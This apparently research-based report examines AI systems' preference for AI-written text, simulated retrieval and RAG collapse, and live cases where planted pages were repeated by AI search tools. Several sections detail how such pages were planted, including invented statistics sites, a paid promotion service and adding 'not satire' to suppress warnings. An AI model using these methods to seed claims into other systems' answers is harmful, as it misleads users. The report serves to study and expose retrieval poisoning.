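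The human comparison was small, with 214 choices for GPT-4's product descriptions, and the human assistants weren't shoppers spending their own money. The order of the texts also affected the models' choices. In one set of 79 valid product comparisons, GPT-4 picked the first description 75 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which stops the order from favouring human or AI text but pulls the result towards 50 per cent, so the real preference may have been stronger. All of these models are now old. The near-even results for the small Qwen model also show that the preference isn't universal.

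Laurito and colleagues warn that a preference for AI-written text could work like a tax, because sellers and applicants would have to pay for an AI to write their texts in order to compete.

### A model's own text, and better text

The table also shows that a preference for AI text need not be a preference for the model's own text. Mixtral chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-3.5 chose them more often than its own. Models may still favour their own text to a smaller degree. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer, GPT-4's preference for the AI-written product text rose by 26 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by only 15. This is weak evidence, because the increases for abstracts were almost equal, at 17 and 18 points, and GPT-3.5's preference had less room to rise on products.

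Druck and Smith cite research by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showing that language models prefer text they generated themselves. In Druck and Smith's own simulations, models cited articles based on their own answers far more often than other AI-written pages, even when the quality scores were similar. But those articles shared both the model's conclusion and its style, so either could have caused the preference. A test could separate the two by having a second model write up the first model's answer while the first model writes up a different answer. If the first model still favoured the article containing its own answer, agreement would matter more than style.

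AI-written pages can also rank higher because they contain more of what the searcher needs. For 1,000 queries, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, had GPT-5-nano combine pages from Google's results into new articles and add distinctive keywords from those pages. An AI judge found the correct answer in 67 per cent of the new articles and 52 per cent of the original pages. When the new articles made up half the collection, they took 68 per cent of the top ten places under BM25 and 76 per cent under a ranker that used GPT-5-nano. BM25 had mostly favoured human originals over plain rewrites, so its result here is more likely due to the added keywords and combined content than to AI style.

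The same model also wrote misleading articles in which it replaced facts with plausible errors. When these made up half the collection, they took 24 per cent of the top ten places under BM25 and almost none under the GPT-5-nano ranker. GPT-5-nano therefore did not favour all AI text, or even all of its own. The errors may not be the only reason it ranked these articles low, because the articles were not based on the Google pages and may also have matched the queries less well.

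### What a preference could do to reviews

An AI system that favours AI-written prose would help both genuine and fake reviews. For example, a buyer who has worn a pair of headphones for a month may ask a chatbot to tidy their notes into a review, while a seller may ask the same chatbot for fifty reviews by customers who don't exist. Only the buyer's review contains any evidence about the headphones.

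An AI-written review's chance of being quoted by a shopping assistant depends on how strongly the assistant prefers AI text. Suppose a shop has 400 reviews of a pair of headphones, 40 of them AI-written, and its assistant picks one to quote. With no preference, the chance of quoting an AI-written review is 10 per cent. If the assistant favours AI text by 55 to 45, as a typical biased retriever does, the chance rises to 12 per cent. If it favours AI text by 88 to 12, as GPT-4 favoured product descriptions it had written, the chance rises to 45 per cent. These figures assume that odds measured on pairs also hold for a choice among hundreds of reviews, which may not be true.

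A quoted review still might not change the recommendation. An assistant that relies on the average star rating would give the same advice whoever wrote the text. One that summarises the reviews could be more vulnerable, since fifty invented reviews praising the battery might look like a consensus. Repetition would cause this effect even if the assistant had no preference for AI prose.

None of the experiments above tested this step. Laurito and colleagues came closest, but they changed the seller's description, not the customers' reviews. A suitable test would give an assistant two similar products with the same ratings and the same complaints, have AI rewrite the reviews of one, and then swap which product gets the rewritten reviews. If the assistant recommended whichever product had the rewritten reviews, their style would be the cause. Another version with invented reviews could measure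 the effect of false content separately.

In peer review, where researchers assess a paper before publication, an editor may have only three reports, so retrieval hardly matters. If AI wrote one of them and the editor asked a model which was the most convincing, a model with no preference would pick the AI-written report a third of the time. A model that favoured it as strongly as GPT-4 favoured its own abstracts would pick it 63 per cent of the time. An editor who read the reports without AI, and had the same preference as the human research assistants, would pick it 49 per cent of the time, so more than half of the increase from a third to 63 per cent would come from a preference that people share.

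## What happens when AI systems keep retrieving AI-written pages?

In simulations, AI-written pages soon fill most of the top search results, and a model that keeps retrieving articles made from its own answers ends up giving nearly the same answer every time. This happens without retraining because each search draws on a changed set of pages. The share of correct answers often stays level, so a company that monitors only accuracy could miss the change. However, the simulations add AI-written pages to collections that receive no new human writing, so the process runs faster than it would on the web.

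Researchers use two similar terms for these effects. Retrieval collapse means that AI-written documents displace others in search results. RAG collapse means that a system's answers converge as it retrieves articles made from its own earlier output.

### How AI-written pages take over the results

Yu and colleagues at the search company NAVER measured how quickly the sources change, using articles that GPT-5-nano had written by combining Google results. They started with ten of Google's pages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries and added one article per query in each of 20 rounds. Each query had 10 AI-written articles among 20 documents in round 10, and 20 among 30 in round 20.

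The researchers tracked three rates. The pool rate is the AI-written share of all the documents, the exposure rate is the AI-written share of the top ten results, and the citation rate is the AI-written share of the documents that GPT-5-nano cited in its answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that a larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged to agree with the reference answer.

| Ranker | Round | Pool | Exposure | Citation | Accuracy |
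|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10 | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

In round 10, a ranker with no preference would put five AI-written articles in the top ten. BM25 put 6.8 there on average, leaving 3.2 original pages. By round 20, fewer than two originals remained in the top ten. The AI-written share rose because the pool contained more AI-written articles, not because BM25's preference for them got stronger. In both rounds, the ratio of AI-written articles to originals in the top ten was about 2.1 times the ratio in the pool.

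GPT-5-nano wrote all 20 articles from the ten original pages, and its answers never went back into the pool, so this experiment has no feedback loop. The results show how a growing number of competing articles can crowd out older pages, but not what happens when a model repeatedly reads its own conclusions.

### Why the answers stayed accurate

Of the new articles, 67 per cent were correct, compared with 52 per cent of the pages they displaced. If the documents in BM25's top ten were typical of their kind, the share that were correct would have risen to about 64 per cent by round 20.

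Yet the accuracy of the final answers fell by half a percentage point. A likely explanation is that the articles added little new evidence. GPT-5-nano could copy a correct answer from one page into many articles, but when all ten pages got a question wrong, its only other source was its own memory.

Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" and report a severe loss of source diversity. However, they measured who wrote the documents, not how much their contents differed. An article that combines several pages could cover more viewpoints than any one of those pages.

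They also ran the experiment with misleading articles, only 38 per cent of which contained the correct answer. Under BM25, these took 19 per cent of the top ten places in round 20, but GPT-5-nano almost never cited them, and accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.6 per cent. The paper describes retrieval collapse as a process in which good AI-written pages first become dominant and then make it easier for bad ones to get into the search results. But the researchers tested the two kinds of article separately, so they haven't shown that the first stage leads to the second.

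### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated the missing feedback loop. Each run began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from its current sources. It then expanded one or all of these answers into articles, which Druck and Smith call self-authored references, and these became sources for the next round.

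The three simulations differ in how quickly the articles replace the original pages. The last two columns show how many runs with GPT-5.2 Chat ended in collapse, one for the 101 questions that compare named things, such as restaurants, and the other for the 57 more general questions.

| Simulation | What happens in each round | Rounds | Named things | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source | 10 | 88% | 91% |
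| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One new article joins a pool, and a search selects the ten most relevant passages | 30 | 77% | 75% |

Answers to a question about named things count as collapsed when all ten name exactly the same things. Answers to a general question count as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classifies all ten sampled pairs of answers as paraphrases. Across all experiments, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. The experiments included runs in which Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved its own articles.

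Some questions met the definition of collapse before the model had read any of its own articles. The starting rates Druck and Smith report for each experiment imply about 126 such runs, so the collapsed share rose from roughly 8 per cent to 80. Their control, which had no self-authored references, showed only the normal variation between answers, though they give no figures for it. The control rules out repeated questioning as the cause, but any new article with a clear, complete answer might have had the same effect.

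In one run, Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 for the best current streamers on Twitch, a live video site. In the first round, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. By the fifth round, every name appeared in either all the answers or none. xQc went from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, who appeared in many of the first answers, disappeared. When they ran the same question nine times, a different set of names remained each time.

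This can happen because answers exaggerate the balance of their sources. A name that appeared in about five of ten sources appeared in nearly every answer. Articles written from those answers then mention it too, so it stays in the next round. Rare names can vanish by chance, as they do in training. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning a name, the chance that none of ten answers mentions it is 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10). In Replace All, the name is then missing from every source and can return only from the model's memory.

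Even a name that appeared in all ten first-round answers disappeared by the end in about 7 to 10 per cent of cases. Questions that drew many different names at the start were more resistant to collapse, but the number of names accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

Druck and Smith measured the similarity of the answers but not their quality. They left out factual questions, for which ten identical answers may simply be correct. Someone who asks once for restaurants may be no worse off with a fixed list than a varying one. The harm is that the fixed list no longer reflects disagreement among the original sources, and that chance helped decide which restaurants are on it.

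### Why a single article can change the answers

Collapse often began after one self-authored article. In the second round of Replace One, that article made up 10 to 20 per cent of the sources, and 23 per cent of the questions about named things had already collapsed. In Replace All, where every source was self-authored by the second round, 29 per cent had collapsed.

At that stage of Replace One, the citation rate was 38.9 per cent for self-authored references, 9.4 per cent for other AI-written references and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones. Druck and Smith don't define the rate precisely, but the numbers fit an average share of an answer's citations. One reference at 38.9 per cent and seven or eight others at about 8 per cent add up to roughly 100. (The AI-written share of ChatGPT's references in January was also 38.9 per cent, but that is a coincidence.)

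Better writing explains part of the gap in citation rates. GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight aspects of quality, and the self-authored ones scored higher on most. Their largest lead, 1.23 points, was for answering the question directly. Among 193 references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, self-authored ones still had a citation rate of 38.2 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for the originals.

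Druck and Smith also fitted a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each factor:

citation rate = constant + 0.26 × self-authored − 0.01 × other AI-written + effects of the eight quality scores

The variables "self-authored" and "other AI-written" are each 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. At equal quality scores, a self-authored reference had a citation rate about 26 percentage points higher than a human-written one (95 per cent confidence interval 23 to 29). The small effect for other AI-written pages was not statistically significant.

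A model may cite the article so often because it prefers its own conclusions or style, or because the article covers more of the answer than the other sources do. The model wrote the article from an answer that had already combined those sources, so the article can support almost every sentence of the next answer, while each original page supports only a few. The scores for thoroughness and relevance may not fully measure this difference in coverage. A human editor's summary of the same sources might be cited just as often, but nobody has run that comparison.

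Graphite's commercial interest in AI answers is a reason for caution, but the pair have published their raw data, so others can check the result more easily.

### Five models writing for one index

On the web, a model's sources include text from many other models. Chen, He and colleagues simulated this in *Spiral of Silence* (2024) with five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, that all added documents to a shared search index. The index began with human-written text. The researchers used 200 factual questions from each of four public collections. In the first of ten rounds, each model wrote a short document from memory for every question. In later rounds, each model read the top five search results before writing another.

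Human-written text fell below 10 per cent of the top 50 results for all four collections. The experiment's design partly explains the size of the drop. Five models had each written ten documents for every question, exactly enough to fill the 50 places. All of these documents addressed the question directly, whereas a general collection of human text may contain only a few passages that do.

Answer accuracy held steady, as in the NAVER experiment, but the chance of finding a correct answer among the top five results fell between the first and last rounds, by an average of 21 per cent for one collection and 19 per cent for another. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by looking separately at the questions the models got right and those they got wrong. The results for questions the models got right filled up with documents repeating the right answer, which couldn't improve accuracy, while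 the models' documents on the other questions pushed out human text that could have corrected them.

By the later rounds, fewer than 1 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. Steady accuracy can therefore hide a lasting loss, because a user who checks the search results behind a wrong answer is less likely to find the right one.

False information also lasted in another version of the experiment, in which GPT-3.5 invented wrong answers and the five models wrote the first documents supporting them. In two of the four collections, the systems then gave the invented answers more often than the correct ones. Correct answers became only slightly more common over the following rounds.

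AI text still displaced human text when better models replaced the earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues moved from small models to larger ones over the ten rounds, the share of correct answers in one collection rose from 29.5 to 33.7 per cent, while human text fell from 78 to 6 per cent of BM25's top five results. Some models' documents also became far more visible than others'. At the end, documents by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model held 21 per cent of those places, while documents by a Qwen model of the same size, which wrote in the same rounds, held 1 per cent.

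### Three models discussing Bitcoin

*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether different models become more alike when they share a database. The experiment used one model each from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the database started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's future and added one of them to the database.

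The researchers turned the answers into embeddings, averaged them for each model and combined the distances between the three averages into one number, which fell from about 20 to about 5. At the first step, the Meta model predicted a stable price around $30,000, and the DeepSeek model named PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla as companies adopting cryptocurrency. By step 60, the price and company names were gone, and all three models gave nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, regulation, volatility and security.

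By the end, AI had written 180 of the 200 posts in the database. But each model was also reading more posts, up from 10 to about 100. A larger random sample represents the whole database more closely, so the models' sources would have become more alike even if people had written all the new posts. Wang and colleagues report no run that added human posts instead, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from AI text.

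They also analyse a simpler system in which each model is a mixture of the same bell curves and differs only in the weight it gives to each curve. At every step, a model reads k points from the shared pool and moves its weights about 1/k of the way towards what each point suggests. For two models, this gives:

expected difference after a step ≈ (1 − 1/k)^k × difference before

For large k, the factor is about 0.37, so the expected difference shrinks quickly. The models converge because they all adjust towards the same pool. However, the proof assumes that the pool contains no human data at the start. It also treats an expected difference of zero as proof that the models are identical, but differences of +1 and −1 also average zero. The conclusion may still hold, because random variation between samples shrinks as k grows, but the published sketch doesn't prove that step.

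### Would one model favour another's article?

None of these simulations isolates the influence of one model on another. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano both to write the articles and to answer the questions. In Druck and Smith's study, every model retrieved articles made from its own answers. They leave testing whether one model over-cites another's articles to future work. The two shared-database simulations mix several models, but each model can also retrieve its own text, and neither study traces a change in one model's answers to a particular document written by another.

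Experiments give some indication of whether models favor AI-written passages. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate human-written passages and each model's rewrites of them. When judging how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, but Llama 2 scored its own rewrites higher than the human passages, by 0.56 points out of 5 in one dataset and 0.23 in the other. Llama 2 also scored GPT-3.5's rewrites higher than the human passages, by 0.44 and 0.16 points, so most of its preference was for AI-written text in general.

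Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a similar conclusion from Laurito and colleagues' final data on product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries. Five models had each written texts and chosen between AI-written and human-written versions. For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8 per cent of the time on average, and another model's text 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain. Żatuchin estimates that his analysis would probably have detected an advantage of 5 points but could have missed one of 3.

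This makes it less likely that a model's strong preference for its own prose causes RAG collapse, at least if newer models behave like the five older ones Żatuchin examined. His company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he points out that the answer matters to his business.

A model may still favour its own conclusions. Żatuchin also re-analysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one AI-written passage. In that experiment, a model's own passage had an advantage of about 15 percentage points. Passages by a model from the same family seemed to have a similar advantage, though the sample was only four models. He notes that a passage a model writes from memory repeats the answer it would have given anyway, so the experiment can't show whether the model prefers its own text or any text that agrees with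 it.

An article that a system wrote itself is also likely to agree with the answer the system would give, so its influence could come from either the authorship or the agreement. If agreement matters most, an article by system A could influence system B almost as much as B's own article would, as long as both systems would give similar answers. To test this directly, researchers could have several models write articles from their own answers, then give every article to every model. They would also need human-written articles with the same conclusions to show whether AI authorship adds any influence.

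### What the simulations leave out

The Search simulation's most important omission is new human writing. Over a full run, a pool that starts with about ten human-written pages gains about 30 AI-written articles, so the AI-written share reaches about 75 per cent. If people also added 30 pages in that time, the share would reach only about 43 per cent. Collapse might still happen, since one self-authored reference among ten sources was often enough to start it. Druck and Smith decided not to simulate new human pages because doing so would have required too many further assumptions.

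New human writing is also unevenly spread. People keep reviewing popular restaurants, but a little-known pair of headphones may never get another hands-on test. If the only pages about those headphones are the three guides with the invented battery life of 47 hours, many new human-written pages on other subjects won't help.

The simulations also assume that somebody publishes articles based on a model's answers to a question, and that the model later faces exactly the same question. Real users phrase their questions in many ways, which could bring in different pages. Replace All and Replace One guarantee that the model reads the articles. The Search simulation doesn't, but it selects pages only by the relevance of their text, while a live search engine can also consider a site's reputation and the links to it.

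The simulation also uses the same model, GPT-5.2, throughout, whereas a company might replace its model before 30 rounds' worth of articles had been published and indexed. The old model's articles would then no longer be strictly self-authored, and their effect would depend on how closely the new model's answers matched the old one's. Druck and Smith say their simulations do not prove that RAG collapse is already happening on the web.

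### Filtering and diversifying the results

Druck and Smith suggest removing AI-written pages from search results, removing near-duplicates, or instructing the model to give more varied answers, but they tested none of these. Chen and colleagues had already tried versions of the first two in the five-model simulation, each time giving the models the first five documents that met the rule.

One version used an early ChatGPT detector to keep only documents it classed as human-written. After ten rounds, more than 30 per cent of the top five results were still human-written, a much higher share than without the filter. But the models gave fewer correct answers in all four collections, and in one the score fell by more than 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the detector wrongly removed useful human text. Even a perfect detector could reduce accuracy if the AI-written pages were more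 often correct than the rest, as they were in the main NAVER experiment.

Missed pages would be a problem as well. If ten AI-written pages match a query, a detector that catches 95 per cent of such pages has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. In Replace One, one self-authored article was often enough. A detector would also pass chatbot answers that people had retold in their own words.

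The other filter removed documents that shared too many three-word sequences with the rest of the top five. The models' accuracy stayed the same or improved, but the filter kept only a few human-written documents in the results. Neither filter stopped the decline of human text over the ten rounds.

A filter for similar wording also can't detect whether pages have independent sources. It might keep all three headphone guides because system B reworded two of them, and the shopper would still see the same invented battery life three times. To remove the copies, a system would have to detect that the claim has a single origin, or give more weight to a page whose author had tested the headphones.

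Yu and colleagues propose checking pages before they enter the index. Their suggestions include flagging fluent text that cites few sources and identifying automated publishers by their behaviour. They didn't test either. The first could also flag a careful review by a product's owner, which may cite nothing because it draws on the owner's own experience.

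## What has been observed on the live web?

AI search tools have cited AI-written pages and repeated false claims from them, sometimes within a day of publication. Investigators can observe this because the tools link to their sources, but have mostly had to infer what happened earlier, such as which model wrote a page or whether one site copied another. The clearest cases all involve retrieval, and none shows that a model learned a false claim from AI-written text in training.

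### A Google update that never happened

In 2025 Ray, a search consultant, asked Perplexity for the latest news about search. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that Google had supposedly just released. Core updates are broad changes to how Google ranks pages, and Ray knew that Google hadn't named one in years. Google also already used the name Perspectives for a feature of its results page.

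Perplexity cited two posts on search-marketing agencies' blogs, both containing invented details of the update, so the link between the posts and its answer is fairly secure. It is less certain that AI wrote the posts. Ray calls them AI-generated but doesn't mention a detector or an admission by the agencies. When she found similar articles about a real update in March 2026, she pointed to vague filler text, AI-generated images and support chatbots on the sites. These signs suggest that a publisher uses AI heavily, but they don't prove that a model wrote a particular post or show which model it was.

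Ray also had to infer how the story spread from site to site. Two writers are unlikely to invent the same name and month independently, unless both gave similar prompts to the same model. Copying is more plausible, but a person could have made the original mistake, for example by confusing the existing Perspectives feature with a ranking update. Only the agencies' drafts or prompts could settle this.

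Months later, according to Ray, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools still described the update as real, although further questioning could produce a correction. These later answers are weaker evidence about the two blogs, because by then the claim could have come from copies of the posts or from training data.

### Two planted pages, one of them written by AI

In January 2026 Ray published an AI-generated article on her own blog about another core update that had never happened. According to the article, Google had "approved the update between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real and, when she asked, repeated the part about the pizza. They also connected the detail to real problems Google had with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but warned that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

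This case requires little inference because Ray knew that AI had written the article, hers was the only site making the claim, and nobody else was likely to invent the pizza detail. Since the false story was her idea, her test shows that AI-written text can carry a claim into another system's answers, but not that a model's own mistake spread this way. She deleted the article after other sites began to republish it.

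The BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a similar test. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip about how to manipulate AI tools. In about 20 minutes, he wrote a post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that didn't exist. Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, but Claude did not, according to Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*. Some answers suggested that the post might be a joke, so he added that it was "not satire", which seemed to stop the warnings.

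Germain's test measures the speed of retrieval, not the influence of one AI system on another, because a person wrote the page. Germain's page and Ray's article both reached AI answers within a day, so a page evidently doesn't need to be AI-written to spread that fast. It doesn't need to be on a prominent site either, since Germain's site got very little traffic from search engines.

Google told the BBC that such errors occur in "data voids", subjects with little material to retrieve. Google later changed its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to 24 Kanal's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, but researchers still managed to plant other invented facts.

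### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia is a known case of AI-written web content. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 with 885,279 articles. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI uses AI to generate the articles and takes some of the material from Wikipedia.

In January 2026 the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 model, which cited Grokipedia nine times. The topics included the pay of Iran's Basij militia, the ownership of an Iranian foundation and the life of the historian Richard Evans, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content also appeared in Claude's answers.

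These citations connect systems from rival companies, with Grok as the writer and GPT-5.2 or Claude as the reader. But Search Engine Journal (2026) points out that xAI copied some articles wholesale from Wikipedia. Those articles are mostly human-written, even though they appear on an AI-generated site. To show that AI-written text reached ChatGPT, an investigator would have to compare the cited article with Wikipedia's version.

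Link counts also don't show how much the cited pages changed the answers. An answer that repeated an error found only in Grokipedia would be better evidence. One such error is the claim in its article on the Nobel Prize in Physics that physics is traditionally the first prize awarded at the ceremony.

The Guardian chose the questions, so the nine citations don't show how often ordinary users get answers based on Grokipedia. That rate may also have changed since then. Grokipedia had lost most of its visibility in Google by mid-February 2026, though a site that disappears from Google can remain in ChatGPT's answers for months.

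### 50,000 pages of invented statistics

That happened to stateglobe.com, which the search researcher Metehan Yesilyurt filled with invented statistics. In March 2026 he had GPT-4.1 write more than 50,000 pages for about $50. His prompt was a list of countries and topics plus two sentences of instructions. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM* reproduces in French part of his account from the blog of his employer, Peec AI.

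Google removed almost all of the pages from its index within a month, but ChatGPT was still citing them seven months later. Yesilyurt's analytics software recorded more than 10,000 visits from ChatGPT in that time, or about 50 a day. Such a visit normally means somebody followed a link in an answer. Most readers probably don't click on every source, so ChatGPT likely cited the site in more answers than that. He left out visits with no recorded origin because he thought most came from bots.

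According to the commercial link trackers Ahrefs and Semrush, more than 330 other sites link to stateglobe.com, including those of Shopify, DHL and the web host Bluehost. Besides the academic article and the bank's analysis, Yesilyurt found the figures in an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. He calls this citation laundering, because each new source makes an invented number look more credible. A reader has less reason to doubt the number in a bank's report than on an unknown site.

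Yesilyurt generated the text himself, so its origin is certain, but how the other sites found it is harder to establish. An employee might have found a page through Google in the first month, followed a link from ChatGPT, or used an AI tool that wrote an article and included the citation. AI would have written both the original page and the one citing it only in the last case. Google removed the site early on, so ChatGPT is a likely route for later links, but people could also have used another search engine or copied the figure from a site that already cited it.

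Yesilyurt worries that the numbers will end up in training data, but he gives no evidence that they have. He also has a professional interest in the result. In June, three months after he launched the site, he joined Peec AI, whose software tracks how visible websites are in AI answers. Using that software, he reported that on 7 October stateglobe.com was the second most visible site, after the data company Statista, for a set of questions he was tracking, but that ranking depends on his choice of questions. The links from other sites are better evidence because outsiders can check them.

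### An invented concept, an opinion and a keyboard

The Fudan University experiment is more systematic than these cases, and its published results include what failed. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe posting 27 articles in April 2026, one on each of three topics on each of nine publishing platforms. According to Search Engine Journal, the topics were the fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and a fictional keyboard.

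The researchers added invented names, phrases and figures to the articles, after checking that these didn't already appear in AI answers or web search results. They then asked ten AI search tools five questions about each topic every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
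| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages overstate the posts' success because they leave out tools that never cited a post on the topic and answers from before a tool's first citation. Of all 1,004 answers over the whole week, 176 (17.5 per cent) cited a post and 75 (7.5 per cent) contained a planted detail. If each topic accounted for a third of the answers, about 39 per cent of those on the invented concept cited a post, compared with 5 per cent for the opinion and 9 per cent for the keyboard.

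The keyboard result suggests that novelty alone doesn't make a subject spread. Nobody had written about the keyboard or the Cactus Gravity Protocol before, but a tool asked which keyboard to buy can recommend real ones, while the researchers' posts were the only material on the protocol. The opinion posts had to compete with a large existing discussion. Liu and colleagues don't test these explanations separately.

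Four of the tools that cited the invented concept mainly search the English-language web. Counting from each tool's first citation, Grok cited a post in 30 of 32 answers and included a planted detail in 17. ChatGPT cited a post in 7 of 20 answers and included a planted detail in 2. Google's AI cited one in 15 of 33 and included a detail in 2. Perplexity cited one in 13 of 35 but never repeated a planted detail. It may still have used the posts' general content, but the citations alone don't prove that the posts changed its answers.

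Citations aren't always reliable evidence of influence, because a cited source may not support the answer. In an analysis for the New York Times, the company Oumi found that 56 per cent of AI Overviews' correct answers linked to sources that didn't fully support them.

A follow-up with ten more invented topics had similar success. Nine of the ten produced at least one citation or planted detail, and 680 of 2,100 answers cited a post. The researchers chose platforms because the tools already cited them often, so posts placed elsewhere would probably do worse. In another test, they put 40 posts about one topic on a self-hosted WordPress site, and no tool cited any of them within a week.

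Ray and Germain also used their own sites, but each needed only one post and one day. Search engines may have been checking those established sites more often. Ray's and Germain's questions also had almost no competing sources, while the WordPress posts were about real, little-known places.

The 27 original articles still had an effect after the researchers deleted them on the eleventh day. They kept asking questions for four more days, and each day Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited the deleted posts about the invented concept, perhaps because it was using stored copies.

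Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research method. The service published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated terms planted in the posts. A service like this can place a claim in an AI answer the same evening, although this was a single purchase.

The researchers chose the false facts, and ChatGPT, a rival to Grok, drafted the articles containing them. Grok's answers included claims from those articles, but the researchers posted no human-written versions for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the AI drafting helped the claims spread.

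### A fake disease that reached a journal

An earlier planted falsehood appeared in both chatbots' answers and scientific literature, and may have spread from the first to the second. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by screens and eye-rubbing, and uploaded two fake studies about it. According to ThePrint, one contained the words "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thanked Starfleet Academy.

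Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot described the invented condition as "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) reports that peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies, and that one journal issued a retraction after Nature contacted it. It is unclear how the citations got into the papers. The researchers who cited the studies may have taken the citations from a chatbot, or found the studies themselves and not read them carefully.

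People invented this hoax, so, like the hot-dog page, it is mainly evidence about how AI systems handle false sources. Asking a single question also isn't enough to check whether a planted fact has lasted, because ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

### Which cases come to light

The table separates the links that people observed from those they had to infer.

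| Case | Who wrote the source | Observed | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perspective" update | AI, in Ray's judgement | Perplexity cited two blogs | Which model wrote the posts; how the claim spread between sites |
| Pizza article | AI, as its publisher confirms | AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated a unique claim | Which model wrote it |
| Grokipedia | Grok, with some text from Wikipedia | GPT-5.2 cited it nine times | How much AI-written text shaped the answers |
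| stateglobe.com | GPT-4.1, as its operator confirms | Visits from ChatGPT; links from over 330 sites | How those sites found the figures; any use in training |
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | ChatGPT, then edited by people | Eight tools cited the posts; several repeated planted details | Whether AI drafting made a difference |
| Hot-dog ranking | A person | Three AI products repeated it | No AI-written source involved |
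| Bixonimania | A hoax devised by people | Chatbots and journal papers treated it as real | How it reached the papers |

People noticed all of these cases because they involved something false or invented. Ray recognised the nonexistent update because she follows Google's updates for a living. One of her clients had sent her false information from an AI-written agency blog without realising it was wrong. If the two blogs had accurately described a real update, Perplexity could have relied on them in the same way, and Ray would have had no reason to check its sources.

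Reported errors may therefore be a tiny share of the total influence. Suppose AI search tools take 1,000 claims from AI-written pages, 50 of them are false, and readers notice one in ten of those. The public would hear about only five of the 1,000 cases, all of them errors. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the published incidents can't show how often AI systems influence one another or how often the result is wrong.

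Planted facts have a different bias. Researchers choose claims that nobody else has made so that they can tell where an answer came from, but these claims also have the fewest competing sources. The weak results for the opinion and the keyboard suggest that a new page usually has less effect on a subject that many people have already written about. Failed attempts are also less likely to make the news than successful ones.

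Ray could open Perplexity's two sources and see that they were unreliable. Influence through training is even easier to miss, because the answer may come without links to check.

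## Can a page be traced to the model that wrote it?

Software can usually detect whether AI wrote a long, unedited English text. It can often identify the laboratory too, if it is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but seldom the exact model. An investigator tracing the headphone guide with the invented battery life mainly needs to identify the laboratory, because only the company that runs system A can search its logs for the prompt that produced the page.

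### How a detector reaches a verdict

To train a detector, a developer collects human-written and AI-written texts, ideally on the same subjects so that the detector can't rely on topic. Training adjusts the detector's weights until it gives AI-written texts high scores and human-written texts low ones. The developer then chooses a threshold score above which the detector flags a text as AI-written. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones.

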